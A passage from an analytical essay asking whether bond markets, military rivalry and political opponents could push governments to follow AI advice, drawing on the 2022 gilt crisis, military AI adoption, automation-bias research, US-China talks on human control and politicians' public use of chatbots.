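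Higher interest rates made most of the pension schemes behind these funds better off, because the present value of future pensions fell by more than the schemes' assets. The schemes were not going bankrupt, but their funds needed cash within days. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, estimates that they faced demands for about £66 billion in the days before the Bank stepped in. On the Monday evening, fund managers had warned of at least £50 billion in extra sales, in a market that normally traded £12 billion of these gilts a day.

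The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts each weekday until 14 October. In the final week it raised the daily limit to £10 billion, according to a second letter from Cunliffe. It needed to buy only about £19 billion in total, because the offer calmed the market.

The government retreated in stages. Kwarteng restored the top rate of tax on 3 October. On 14 October Truss dismissed him and accepted a rise in company tax that she had promised to cancel. Three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, dropped most of the remaining measures. ICAEW's *mini budget almost entirely reversed* (2022) puts the value of the reversals at £32 billion a year. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, 27 days after the mini-budget.

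### Ignored advice, bad policy or borrowed money

The government kept the forecast secret and announced large tax cuts without saying how it would fund them, at a time when pension funds had borrowed too much. Because these things happened together, it is hard to attribute the consequences only to the leader ignoring experts.

The best-measured effect is that of the pension funds. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) uses records of almost every trade. The funds mostly held long-term gilts, which the tax cuts would have hit hardest anyway. To separate the two effects, the paper compares trades made within the same hour in pairs of gilts that fell due at nearly the same time and differed mainly in how much of each the funds had owned at the start of September. News about the tax cuts should have affected both gilts in a pair equally.

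At the worst point, forced selling had made the gilts favoured by the funds about 7% cheaper than nearly identical gilts. The gap had closed by the end of October, which suggests that the sellers had no special knowledge about the government's finances. Pinter and colleagues estimate that the funds caused at least half of the fall in long-term gilt prices after the mini-budget. Hedge funds could have narrowed the gap by buying the cheaper gilts, but some seem to have waited for prices to fall further.

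So investors' opinion of the policy explains at most half of the fall in gilt prices, and rising interest rates worldwide explain some of that. The government could still be to blame, because pension funds had to sell only after something else had pushed prices down. BBC's *How much market chaos did the mini-budget cause?* shows that no other G7 country's borrowing costs jumped in the same way after 23 September. But if pension funds had borrowed less, Truss might have stayed in office despite the initial fall.

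The effect of the missing forecast is much harder to isolate. Sanjay Raja of Deutsche Bank and Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government both told MPs that sidelining the OBR had contributed, and Truss had also let Kwarteng dismiss the Treasury's most senior official in his first week. Investors who know that a minister is withholding a forecast have good reason to assume it is bad. But the timing suggests that the policy mattered more. Investors knew about the refusal before the mini-budget, but the large market movements came after it. Yields fell sharply again on 17 October, when Hunt cancelled the tax cuts, a month before the OBR published a new forecast. Hunt had already committed himself to publishing one, though, so that commitment may explain part of the fall.

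The OBR also never told Kwarteng what to do. Its draft predated the tax cuts and did not assess them. The draft contained enough to show that the cuts would break the government's own debt rule several times over, but it was a forecast, and he was free to change the rule. Investors reacted most clearly to a large deficit with no plan to close it, and deficits were what Mosley's fund managers had said they watched.

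Conservative MPs, rather than investors, forced Truss out. Lenders had withdrawn hundreds of mortgage deals and raised rates on others, the party had collapsed in the polls, and MPs decided they would lose their seats if she stayed. Market pressure worked so quickly because it reached MPs through voters. President Erdoğan, who faced weaker opposition inside his party and a more compliant press, held out against the markets for about 21 months.

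Parliament's response is closer to what the argument about AI predicts. *OBR head makes case for rule change after disastrous mini-budget* (Dunton, 2022) reports that the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, told MPs in November 2022 that there was a strong case for requiring a forecast with every non-emergency budget. A law passed in 2024 now ensures that the OBR assesses any major tax or spending measures. Under this law, a government must obtain the forecast but is free to ignore what it implies.

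### Andy Burnham and the bond market

In September 2025 Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, said that Britain should stop being "in hock" to the bond markets, and gilt yields rose. In May 2026, as he prepared to challenge Keir Starmer for the Labour leadership, the ten-year gilt yield reached 5.1%, well above its peak under Liz Truss. Analysts warned that Burnham would borrow more than other candidates. Paula Barker, a Labour MP who supported him, replied that the markets would "have to fall into line" (City AM, *Labour MP*).

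Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, and the ten-year yield rose to 4.97% after his first speech (Young 2026, *Borrowing costs rise as Burnham vows biggest shake-up in 40 years*). He promised a large programme of council housing and took value added tax off household electricity bills from October. But his finance minister was John Healey, whom Watts (2026), in *Bond Watch*, describes as a relatively prudent choice. In September Burnham stood by his remark that the UK should be less "in hock", but explained that he meant heavy borrowing left the country over-exposed (LBC, *Andy Burnham stands by warning UK should be less 'in hock'*). He denied ever wanting to abandon spending restraint.

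Healey's first Budget, on 28 October, was small. He raised a tax on banks for 15 months, increased gambling taxes and gave 20 million homes £100 each towards their energy bills. He also reduced the safety margin under the government's borrowing rules from about £24 billion to £15 billion. The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026) reported that gilts barely moved as he spoke. Britain had just announced that it would sell more gilts than planned. Over the next two weeks, the ten-year yield still fell by almost a quarter of a point, more than American or German yields did, according to Deutsche Bank estimates in EconoTimes' *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says* (2026).

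Global conditions helped push up British yields, so their level doesn't show how investors judged Burnham. Yields reached 5.27% on 2 September, the highest in 18 years, but bond prices were falling worldwide that week, according to Business Quarter's *Gilt surge tightens UK fiscal headroom* (2026). They peaked above 5.4% on 9 October, after war in the Middle East had raised energy prices and while investors expected the Bank of England to keep raising interest rates. On 30 November Britain paid 5.17%, compared with 4.98% for the United States and 3.27% for Germany, according to the German market report *Britische Staatsanleihen* (2026). British yields were lower when Truss fell, but they had risen too fast for pension funds and mortgage lenders to adjust.

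Pound Sterling Live linked one rise in bond yields to Burnham's statement in Parliament that national security could not come at the expense of social security. A single day's movement is weak evidence of that link, because energy prices and interest rate expectations were also pushing yields up. In the same article, Rupert Harrison, an adviser to the investment firm PIMCO, makes the more plausible claim that the bond market was defining Burnham's choices in the Budget.

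If Harrison is right, Burnham acted in anticipation of market pressure. No crisis forced him to appoint Healey or keep the Budget small, but he had seen what happened to Truss. He may also simply believe in controlling borrowing, as he now says he always did, which would lead him to act the same way. Either way, markets seem to limit how much he borrows. Within that limit he has raised taxes on banks, cut taxes on electricity and protected welfare spending, none of which is on Friedman's list.

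### What would change if investors used AI

On this evidence, lenders could force a government to follow AI advice about its total borrowing, and perhaps about inflation. They could do it within weeks, far sooner than voters could. A minister in a rich country could still override the AI on most other questions, as long as she could show how she would pay for her decisions. She would have less freedom in a poorer country or one that had borrowed heavily.

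Investors with AI systems could study far more policies than Mosley's fund managers did. Suppose a fund holds £1 billion of gilts, and the minister's refusal to reform the food tax makes the country very slightly less able to repay its debts, enough to justify a yield 0.001 percentage points higher. If the price of the fund's gilts falls by about 8% for each percentage point that yields rise, the refusal costs the fund £80,000. That might not justify paying several analysts for weeks of work, but it would easily justify spending a few pounds on an AI, so the fund would start to watch the food tax.

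The minister would hardly notice an extra 0.001 percentage points of interest. Britain plans to sell about £250 billion of gilts this year, so the increase would cost £2.5 million a year. AI would make it easier for lenders to find out about a policy, but it would not make the policy matter more to them. They would charge more interest for each refusal to follow advice in proportion to its effect on inflation or the risk of default, and that effect is tiny for one tax reform in a rich country. If a government overrode good advice hundreds of times, the costs might add up, and AI would make the pattern easier to detect.

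Companies deciding where to build might respond more strongly, since a single tax or regulation can determine whether a factory is profitable. An AI system could compare the rules of fifty countries in an afternoon, including the exemptions that governments have used to keep revenue while advertising low rates. Tax competition could then spread from headline rates to the detailed rules. But factories take years to build and are expensive to abandon, so this pressure would build more slowly than a run on bonds.

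AI could also make lenders' mistakes larger. If many funds relied on the same model and its assessment of a budget was wrong, they would sell together, much as the pension funds did in 2022. A minister who expected this would have reason to find out what that model recommended and follow it, even if her own ministry's system gave better advice.

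## Historical record: military rivalry and the pressure to copy

Invasion by a hostile neighbour is a greater threat to a government than higher interest charged by distrustful lenders. Writers who expect AI advice to become compulsory therefore rely heavily on rivalry between states. Their argument resembles the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz's in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that no world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself, and those that do it badly suffer. He concluded that states copy the methods of the most successful military power. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the other continental powers and Japan copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz attributed this to their distance from the main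 competition.

Waltz based his theory on competition between firms, but he noted that firms often go out of business and states seldom disappear. Most of the copying he described came from anticipation. Governments saw what had happened to France and changed their armies before anyone attacked them.

Rulers also came to depend on the general staff for advice. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible. The staff had stopped preparing a separate plan for the east in 1913, and he said it could not improvise one for a million men. Hermann von Staabs, who had once run the staff's railway section, later argued that trains could have taken four of the seven armies east. The Kaiser had the legal authority to decide,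 but he had no other plan and nobody else to ask. When the British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, he let Moltke go ahead in the west.

### Armies that copied Prussia, and innovations that spread slowly

João Resende-Santos tested Waltz's claim on South America in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). In 1885, Chile hired a German captain, Emil Körner, to reform its officer training. It had just beaten Peru and Bolivia and feared they would seek revenge, and it had a border dispute with Argentina. Argentina responded by bringing in German instructors for a new war academy in 1900 and introducing conscription in 1901. Brazil faced less danger and moved more slowly. It sent some officers to train in Germany, but after Germany lost the First World War it hired a French mission instead. As Waltz would expect, the countries under most threat copied first, and they copied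 the most recent victor.

It is less clear that copying made them stronger. William Sater and Holger Herwig argued in *The Grand Illusion* (1999) that Chile's army adopted Prussian drill and uniforms but remained badly organised. Chile and Argentina never fought each other, so no war showed which had reformed better. Körner also influenced Chilean politics by joining the rebels who overthrew the president in the civil war of 1891.

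Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how quickly and widely a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and a navy that wants them has to retrain its crews and promote pilots over battleship officers, so very few navies built a carrier fleet. Suicide bombing costs little, but it spread mainly among newer militant groups. Older ones, such as the Provisional IRA, had established ways of fighting and did not adopt it.

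An army can rent an AI planning system for far less than the price of an aircraft carrier, so cost will not hold many countries back. Changing the organisation is harder, because officers spend decades learning to command and have little reason to help a machine take over the part of the job that earns them promotion. Horowitz's theory implies that armies will start consulting AI quickly but be slow to let it decide.

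### How rarely war eliminates states

In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. By that measure, about half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone, but since 1945 conquest has almost never ended a state permanently. One exception is South Vietnam, which North Vietnam absorbed in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months.

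Fazal attributes the decline in conquest since 1945 to a norm against it, which the United States has often had an interest in enforcing. She also found that states caught between two rivals were especially likely to lose their independence, as Poland did in 1939, and good advice can't change a country's location. Since 1945 powerful states have replaced foreign governments more often than they have taken over their territory, so a leader can still lose office because her country is weak. Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine shows that the norm doesn't prevent every attack. If the norm collapsed, the pressure to copy rivals that Waltz described would increase.

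Military rivalry would hardly affect most domestic policy. If ending the reduced tax rate on food and heating made the economy half a percent larger, and defence kept its share of national income, the army's budget would also grow by half a percent. An increase that small would not determine whether a neighbour invaded.

### Rulers who keep their armies weak

Some rulers reject better military practices that they know about and can afford. Caitlin Talmadge explained why in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). A ruler who fears invasion should promote officers on merit, train units to fight together, and let commanders share information and act without asking permission. But these practices would also help officers who wanted to overthrow him. A ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion therefore promotes loyal officers, restricts training and keeps commanders apart.

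South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, restricted his army for fear of a coup while it was fighting an insurgency, and it performed poorly. His fear was reasonable, since his own officers killed him in a coup in 1963. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein kept similar restrictions for more than five years of war with Iran. He relaxed them for selected units only after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, when losing the war had become a greater threat to his rule than a coup. Those units retook the peninsula in less than two days in 1988.

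Talmadge's cases are the clearest evidence that a leader's concern for staying in power can outweigh good advice about surviving foreign threats. They also show that this resistance has a limit, because Saddam gave way once the external danger was great enough. But he had nearly six years to change course, and a country facing a faster war might not have that long.

An AI adviser could change the calculation for such a ruler in either direction. He may prefer it to a talented general because it cannot lead troops against him. But the engineers who maintain it, or a foreign company that supplies it, could alter its recommendations. A system that gave every commander an accurate picture of the battlefield would also help plotters.

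### The race for military AI

The US Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a January memo by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He called military AI a race and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and no country had yet lost a war for lack of AI, so he was acting on a danger he anticipated.

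The memo puts pressure on officials who are slow to adopt AI. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Funding will depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. Exercises that don't use AI meaningfully face a funding review. An officer who distrusted an AI planning tool could therefore cost her unit money by avoiding it, even if no enemy gained an advantage.

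One of the memo's projects will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano see the department's wider push for AI as a shift in who holds decision-making authority. The push may lead to such a shift, but Hegseth ordered people to use AI, not to follow its recommendations.

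His attitude to testing could make it harder to know when they should. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. Some of those barriers are probably needless paperwork. But testers are the people most likely to discover that a system gives bad advice, and they will find fewer problems if they have to hurry.

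China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was approaching. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, reported in 2017 that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies.

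China's army has another reason to want machine advice. It last fought a major war in 1979, and its own newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. But the Communist Party insists on political control of the army, so it shares some of the worries that Talmadge described. In 2024, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many doubted whether military AI would be reliable enough. These writings show what Chinese officers discuss, which may differ from what the army has built.

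### What AI does in current wars

Bloomberg reported that American forces used Maven, a system that finds possible targets in images and other data, to help choose targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported the same year that an American army corps using Maven could match the best targeting unit of the Iraq War with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. An army without such a system would be at a serious disadvantage against one that had it.

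But an army can need AI without having to follow its advice. In the same Bloomberg report, an American official said people checked Maven's suggestions. Her command had also tried software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, but it often did worse than human officers. AI has improved enormously since then, so such software may now do better than the officers, but the trial shows that a system can be indispensable for finding targets and still give poor advice about attacking them.

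The most disturbing account of deference comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

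If the officers' account is accurate, people approved the attacks without much judgement. But the officers said their superiors pressed them for more targets, and no rival army was deciding faster, so competition between states doesn't explain why they had only 20 seconds.

### Who trusts a machine in a security decision

People may defer too much even when they have time to think. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The experiment also varied the adviser's stated competence.

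People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

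The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and identifying an aircraft has a correct answer, unlike choosing between war plans. Still, the result is a warning about rapid adoption, because Hegseth's memo would give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, many of whom would soon know a little about AI.

Training can change how much officers defer to machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis, and finds that the Army relied more on automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster in 1988 either, when the crew of the Aegis ship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people. The system correctly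 showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Both services prepared for the same possible enemies, so competition did not dictate how much control they gave to machines.

### Can rivals agree to keep people in charge?

The fifth condition of the argument is that rivals cannot agree to hold back, but several already have on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of any decision to use them. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must make that decision, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

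States can safely make this promise if they expect to be able to strike back after a nuclear attack. A president whose submarines would survive an attack can take time to find out whether a warning is real. Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has a much stronger reason to automate.

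A government might also automate to frighten its enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order retaliation, but not that a machine would. A government could therefore gain by giving up the power to change its mind, as it can by making its central bank independent.

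A rival's human officers can protect a country as much as its own officers do. In September 1983 Soviet computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the warning false. His decision may have saved American lives as well as Soviet ones. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz suggest that states might therefore insist that their adversaries keep human control of their armed forces. They reason that fully autonomous weapons could be worse than foreign officers, even if those officers are not trustworthy.

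An invented example shows when states would want such a deal. Two equally strong states can each hand military decisions to AI. If only one does, its chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 70%. Each state's AI also adds a 0.5% chance a year of an accidental war. A state defeated in a war loses 100 points, and each state loses 100 points in an accidental war.

| Who hands decisions to AI | Our state's yearly gain or loss if the risk of ordinary war is 1% | If the risk is 5% |
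|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only our state | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Only the rival | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Both | −1.0 | −1.0 |

When the risk of war is 1%, our state does better to keep people in charge, whatever its rival does, so restraint needs no treaty. When the risk is 5%, each state does better to hand control to AI, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The better choice changes at a risk of 2.5%, but it would change at 25% if an accidental war were ten times as harmful, as a nuclear one might be. Agreements should therefore be easiest to keep for nuclear weapons and in calm periods, and most likely to break down in a crisis. At both 1% and 5%, our state gains if its rival keeps people in charge, as Fujimoto and Benz's proposal assumes.

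The United States and China have begun to talk about such limits. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use different names for AI because the Trump administration calls it "super intelligence", or SI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought these results might be close to the most the two countries could manage, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

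They went a little further in November. Before a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Donald Trump met Xi there on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The governments planned another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

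The commitment is weak. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the summit. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control but did not mention military operations. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. After the summit, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Hegseth had already announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

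TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, but no instrument can measure whether an officer has used her own judgement. China and the United States could each prove that a person approves every strike, but that person might have only 20 seconds to decide.

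## Case reports: leaders who consult AI and cabinets that give it a seat

Some civilian leaders have revealed, in interviews or by accident, how they use AI, and three governments have given an AI system a title or a seat. None of these leaders is known to have changed a major policy because an AI recommended it. The cases are therefore better evidence of how opponents and voters react to a leader's use of AI than of what happens to a leader who refuses its advice.

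### A minister, a prime minister and a speechwriter

In March 2025 *New Scientist* published some of the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. It had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, probably the first time anyone had used such a law to get a minister's conversations with a chatbot. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. Critics already thought him too close to technology companies, and the records gave them another example. His department replied that he used ChatGPT but not as a substitute for his officials' advice. Six months later the prime minister, Keir Starmer, made him business secretary, so the records don't seem to have harmed his career.

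Only the question about small businesses touched on policy. ChatGPT's list of reasons included a lack of government support. A minister who reads that before meeting his officials may already be looking for a new subsidy, and nobody could tell from the eventual policy where the idea came from.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot, Le Chat, for a second opinion. According to PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, he asked them what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT and warned that the more he relied on it for simple things, the more likely he was to become overconfident in it. Another critic feared that American technology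 companies could work out the government's strategy from small clues in his questions. His spokesperson said he never gave the chatbots sensitive information, and a columnist at *Dagens industri* defended him.

Asking for the opposite view is far from deference, because the leader must then choose between two arguments. Dignum was worried about what might come later, and her warning resembles Oberman's model, in which people rely on an adviser more each time they follow its advice.

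In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) proposes that governments use publicly controlled systems with verified data instead of foreign commercial chatbots. This would reduce the risk of revealing secrets and would probably reduce errors. It wouldn't resolve Dignum's concern about reliance, since leaders would have more reason to rely on a better system.

Sweden held a parliamentary election in September 2026, thirteen months after the interview. Even if Kristersson's opponents brought up his use of chatbots during the campaign, we can't learn much from the result about what voters thought of it, because they were also judging the rest of his government's four-year record.

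On 13 November 2026, a train passenger photographed one of British prime minister Andy Burnham's aides asking ChatGPT for feedback on a speech. The *Mail on Sunday* published the pictures two days later. LBC's *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* reports that the chatbot compared two versions of a passage about mining communities and suggested how to make it "a little more emotive". Lee Anderson, the chairman of the opposition party Reform UK, said the pictures had exposed the "man-of-the-people act" of "AI Andy" as a sham.

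Burnham's office replied that he wrote most of his own speeches and that the aide had only wanted comments on a finished draft. The Press Association reported that the suggestions did not go into the speech, and Politis' *Με prosecco και ChatGPT επεξεργαζόταν την ομιλία του Βρετανού πρωθυπουργού* found no proof that they did. The following Wednesday, Burnham told Parliament that he had held meetings that morning and, "according to ChatGPT", would hold more later. The joke got a laugh, according to LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs*. Burnham probably would not have brought the story up again if he had expected it to lose him many votes.

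In these three cases, critics objected that voters had not chosen the AI, that foreign companies might learn secrets, or that a politician's words weren't really his own. Nobody argued that the AI had given bad advice. A finance minister could face all the same objections even if her AI system's tax advice were excellent.

### "I asked Gemini"

The fiercest dispute so far was in South Korea. On 20 October 2026, the head of a new police body, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung, which heads of investigating agencies had not usually done. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers, so its chief should keep his distance from them.

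Lee replied the next day on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini". The answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, supported him. According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, the answer said that keeping the agency's head and the chief prosecutor out of cabinet meetings would contradict the law that places both bodies under the president. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that the answer also called the opposition's argument sophistry.

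Opposition politicians attacked Lee for relying on a chatbot, and several then quoted the same chatbot against him. Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the People Power Party, had asked Gemini whether the agency chief's attendance could weaken public confidence in investigations, and it answered yes. He told Lee to stop using Gemini to make unfounded claims look true. Yoon Sang-hyun, of the same party, told a parliamentary hearing that according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked Gemini about Lee's corruption trials, which courts had suspended when he became president, and reported its answer that they should "of course" resume.

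Others mocked the idea. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, asked why the country didn't "just replace the president with Gemini". Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister, said that even "Gemini's grandfather" could not entitle a president to direct investigations. But Han also shared an AI answer that the president would eventually have to stand trial.

Lee said on Thursday that he had already known the answer and had quoted Gemini to show that his critics were ignoring basic facts and logic. His press secretary added that the president had used it to check the law and had not asked it how to govern. This was probably true of the post, since Lee had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January and was using AI to defend that decision. But his critics had some reason to suspect more. Before taking office, he had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his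 aides for research, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

Na Kyung-won, another opposition politician, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". She had obtained an answer warning that presidential supervision could threaten the neutrality of investigations. Yet most of the published answers don't contradict each other, because the law can allow an agency chief to sit in cabinet even if his presence makes people doubt his independence. Lee's question produced an answer about the law, and Kim's produced one about the doubts over independence.

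This is a problem for the idea that an opposition party could force a government to follow AI advice. If the finance minister rejected her system's advice to end the reduced tax rate on food and heating, her opponents could ask the same system whether the reform would create jobs, and publish the answer. But she could ask it whether the reform would make poor families colder in winter, and publish that answer. Both answers might be correct, and voters would still have to choose between jobs and heating.

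In Seoul, neither side appears to have changed its position because of Gemini's answers. An AI's answers might have more influence if an audit office asked the questions and published their exact wording, or if both parties agreed on the wording beforehand. Even then, the two sides would have to agree on what mattered, which was their main disagreement.

Segye Ilbo also objected that Gemini has no official role in interpreting Korean law. A government legal opinion comes from a body that is responsible for it, whereas Google warns users to check Gemini's answers. When a president publishes one of those answers during a legal dispute, people may take it for a ruling. The newspaper added that the presidential office restricts its staff's use of generative AI because it fears leaks and errors.

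### Lee's approval before and after the post

Lee was already unpopular. In September the polling company Realmeter measured his approval at 33.8%, the lowest since he took office, according to The Korea Times' *President Lee's approval rating hits new low amid controversy over Cabinet reshuffle* (2026). Gallup Korea measured it at 37% in early October, according to The Korea Times' *Lee's approval rating remains at 37%* (2026). Pollsters use different methods, so a poll is best compared with others by the same company.

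| Pollster | Before the post | After the post |
|---|---|---|
| Realmeter | 33.8% (7–11 September) | 35.9% (2–6 November) |
| Gallup Korea | 37% (6–8 October) | 40% (17–19 November) |

The later Gallup figure is from 손 (2026), *국민 1001명에게 이 대통령 지지 여부 물었더니…오늘(20일) 나온 결과*. Both companies found slightly higher approval after the dispute than before it. With about 1,000 people in each Gallup poll, chance alone could produce a difference of around four points, so the post could have lowered Lee's approval by a point or two without the change being detectable, but it is unlikely to have lowered it by ten.

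A third poll, the National Barometer Survey, came out every two weeks that autumn. Its late October poll, a few days after the post, had approval at 46% and disapproval at 44%, the first time in several weeks that approval was ahead. By 9–11 November, approval had fallen to 44% and disapproval had risen to 47%, according to The Korea Times' *Lee's disapproval rating again outruns approval rating* (2026). Serious damage from the post would probably have shown first in the October poll.

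Pollsters had other explanations for the falls in Lee's approval rating. Realmeter attributed the small fall in early November to a fight over a bill and a sharp drop in share prices, according to The Korea Times' *President Lee's approval rating falls to 35.9%* (2026). The bill would set up an investigation into allegations that prosecutors had fabricated charges against Lee and others.

The closest measure of public opinion on the post is another result from the National Barometer Survey. In it, 51% of respondents wanted Lee to use social media less to communicate policy, because remarks made without enough thought could cause confusion, while 42% supported his use of it. But the question was about his use of social media in general, so respondents could have been thinking of dozens of other posts.

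This fits the experiments in which Americans disapproved of a party's deceptive use of AI without lowering their opinion of the party. But few voters probably had strong views about who attends cabinet meetings, so Lee's case can't show what would happen to a leader who followed an AI's advice on something that affected people's lives.

### The adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which no opposition party can campaign against, has gone further than any elected government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced on X that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* reports that the system would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.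 The system was to analyse decisions immediately, give technical advice and make policies more efficient.

An advisory member has no vote, so ministers can override it. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, went further at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

Ministers could meet that standard and still have only nominal control. A minister who signs every recommendation without reading it is still responsible for the decision and still has the authority to refuse.

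Later in 2026 the government announced a much larger project, a plan to move half of its services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the cabinet then approved a first list of services and a plan to train 80,000 employees, and the prime minister said he wanted the UAE to lead the world's governments in adopting such systems.

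These official statements document that the cabinet made plans, assigned responsibilities and set a deadline, but they are much weaker evidence of what the AI has done. Both describe cabinet meetings held after the AI system was supposed to have taken its seat. They name the senior people who attended and list dozens of decisions, including a plan to protect rhinoceroses, but neither mentions the AI member or any advice from it. The AI may still have advised on all of those decisions. To show that the seat mattered, the government would have to publish some of the AI's recommendations and what ministers did about them.

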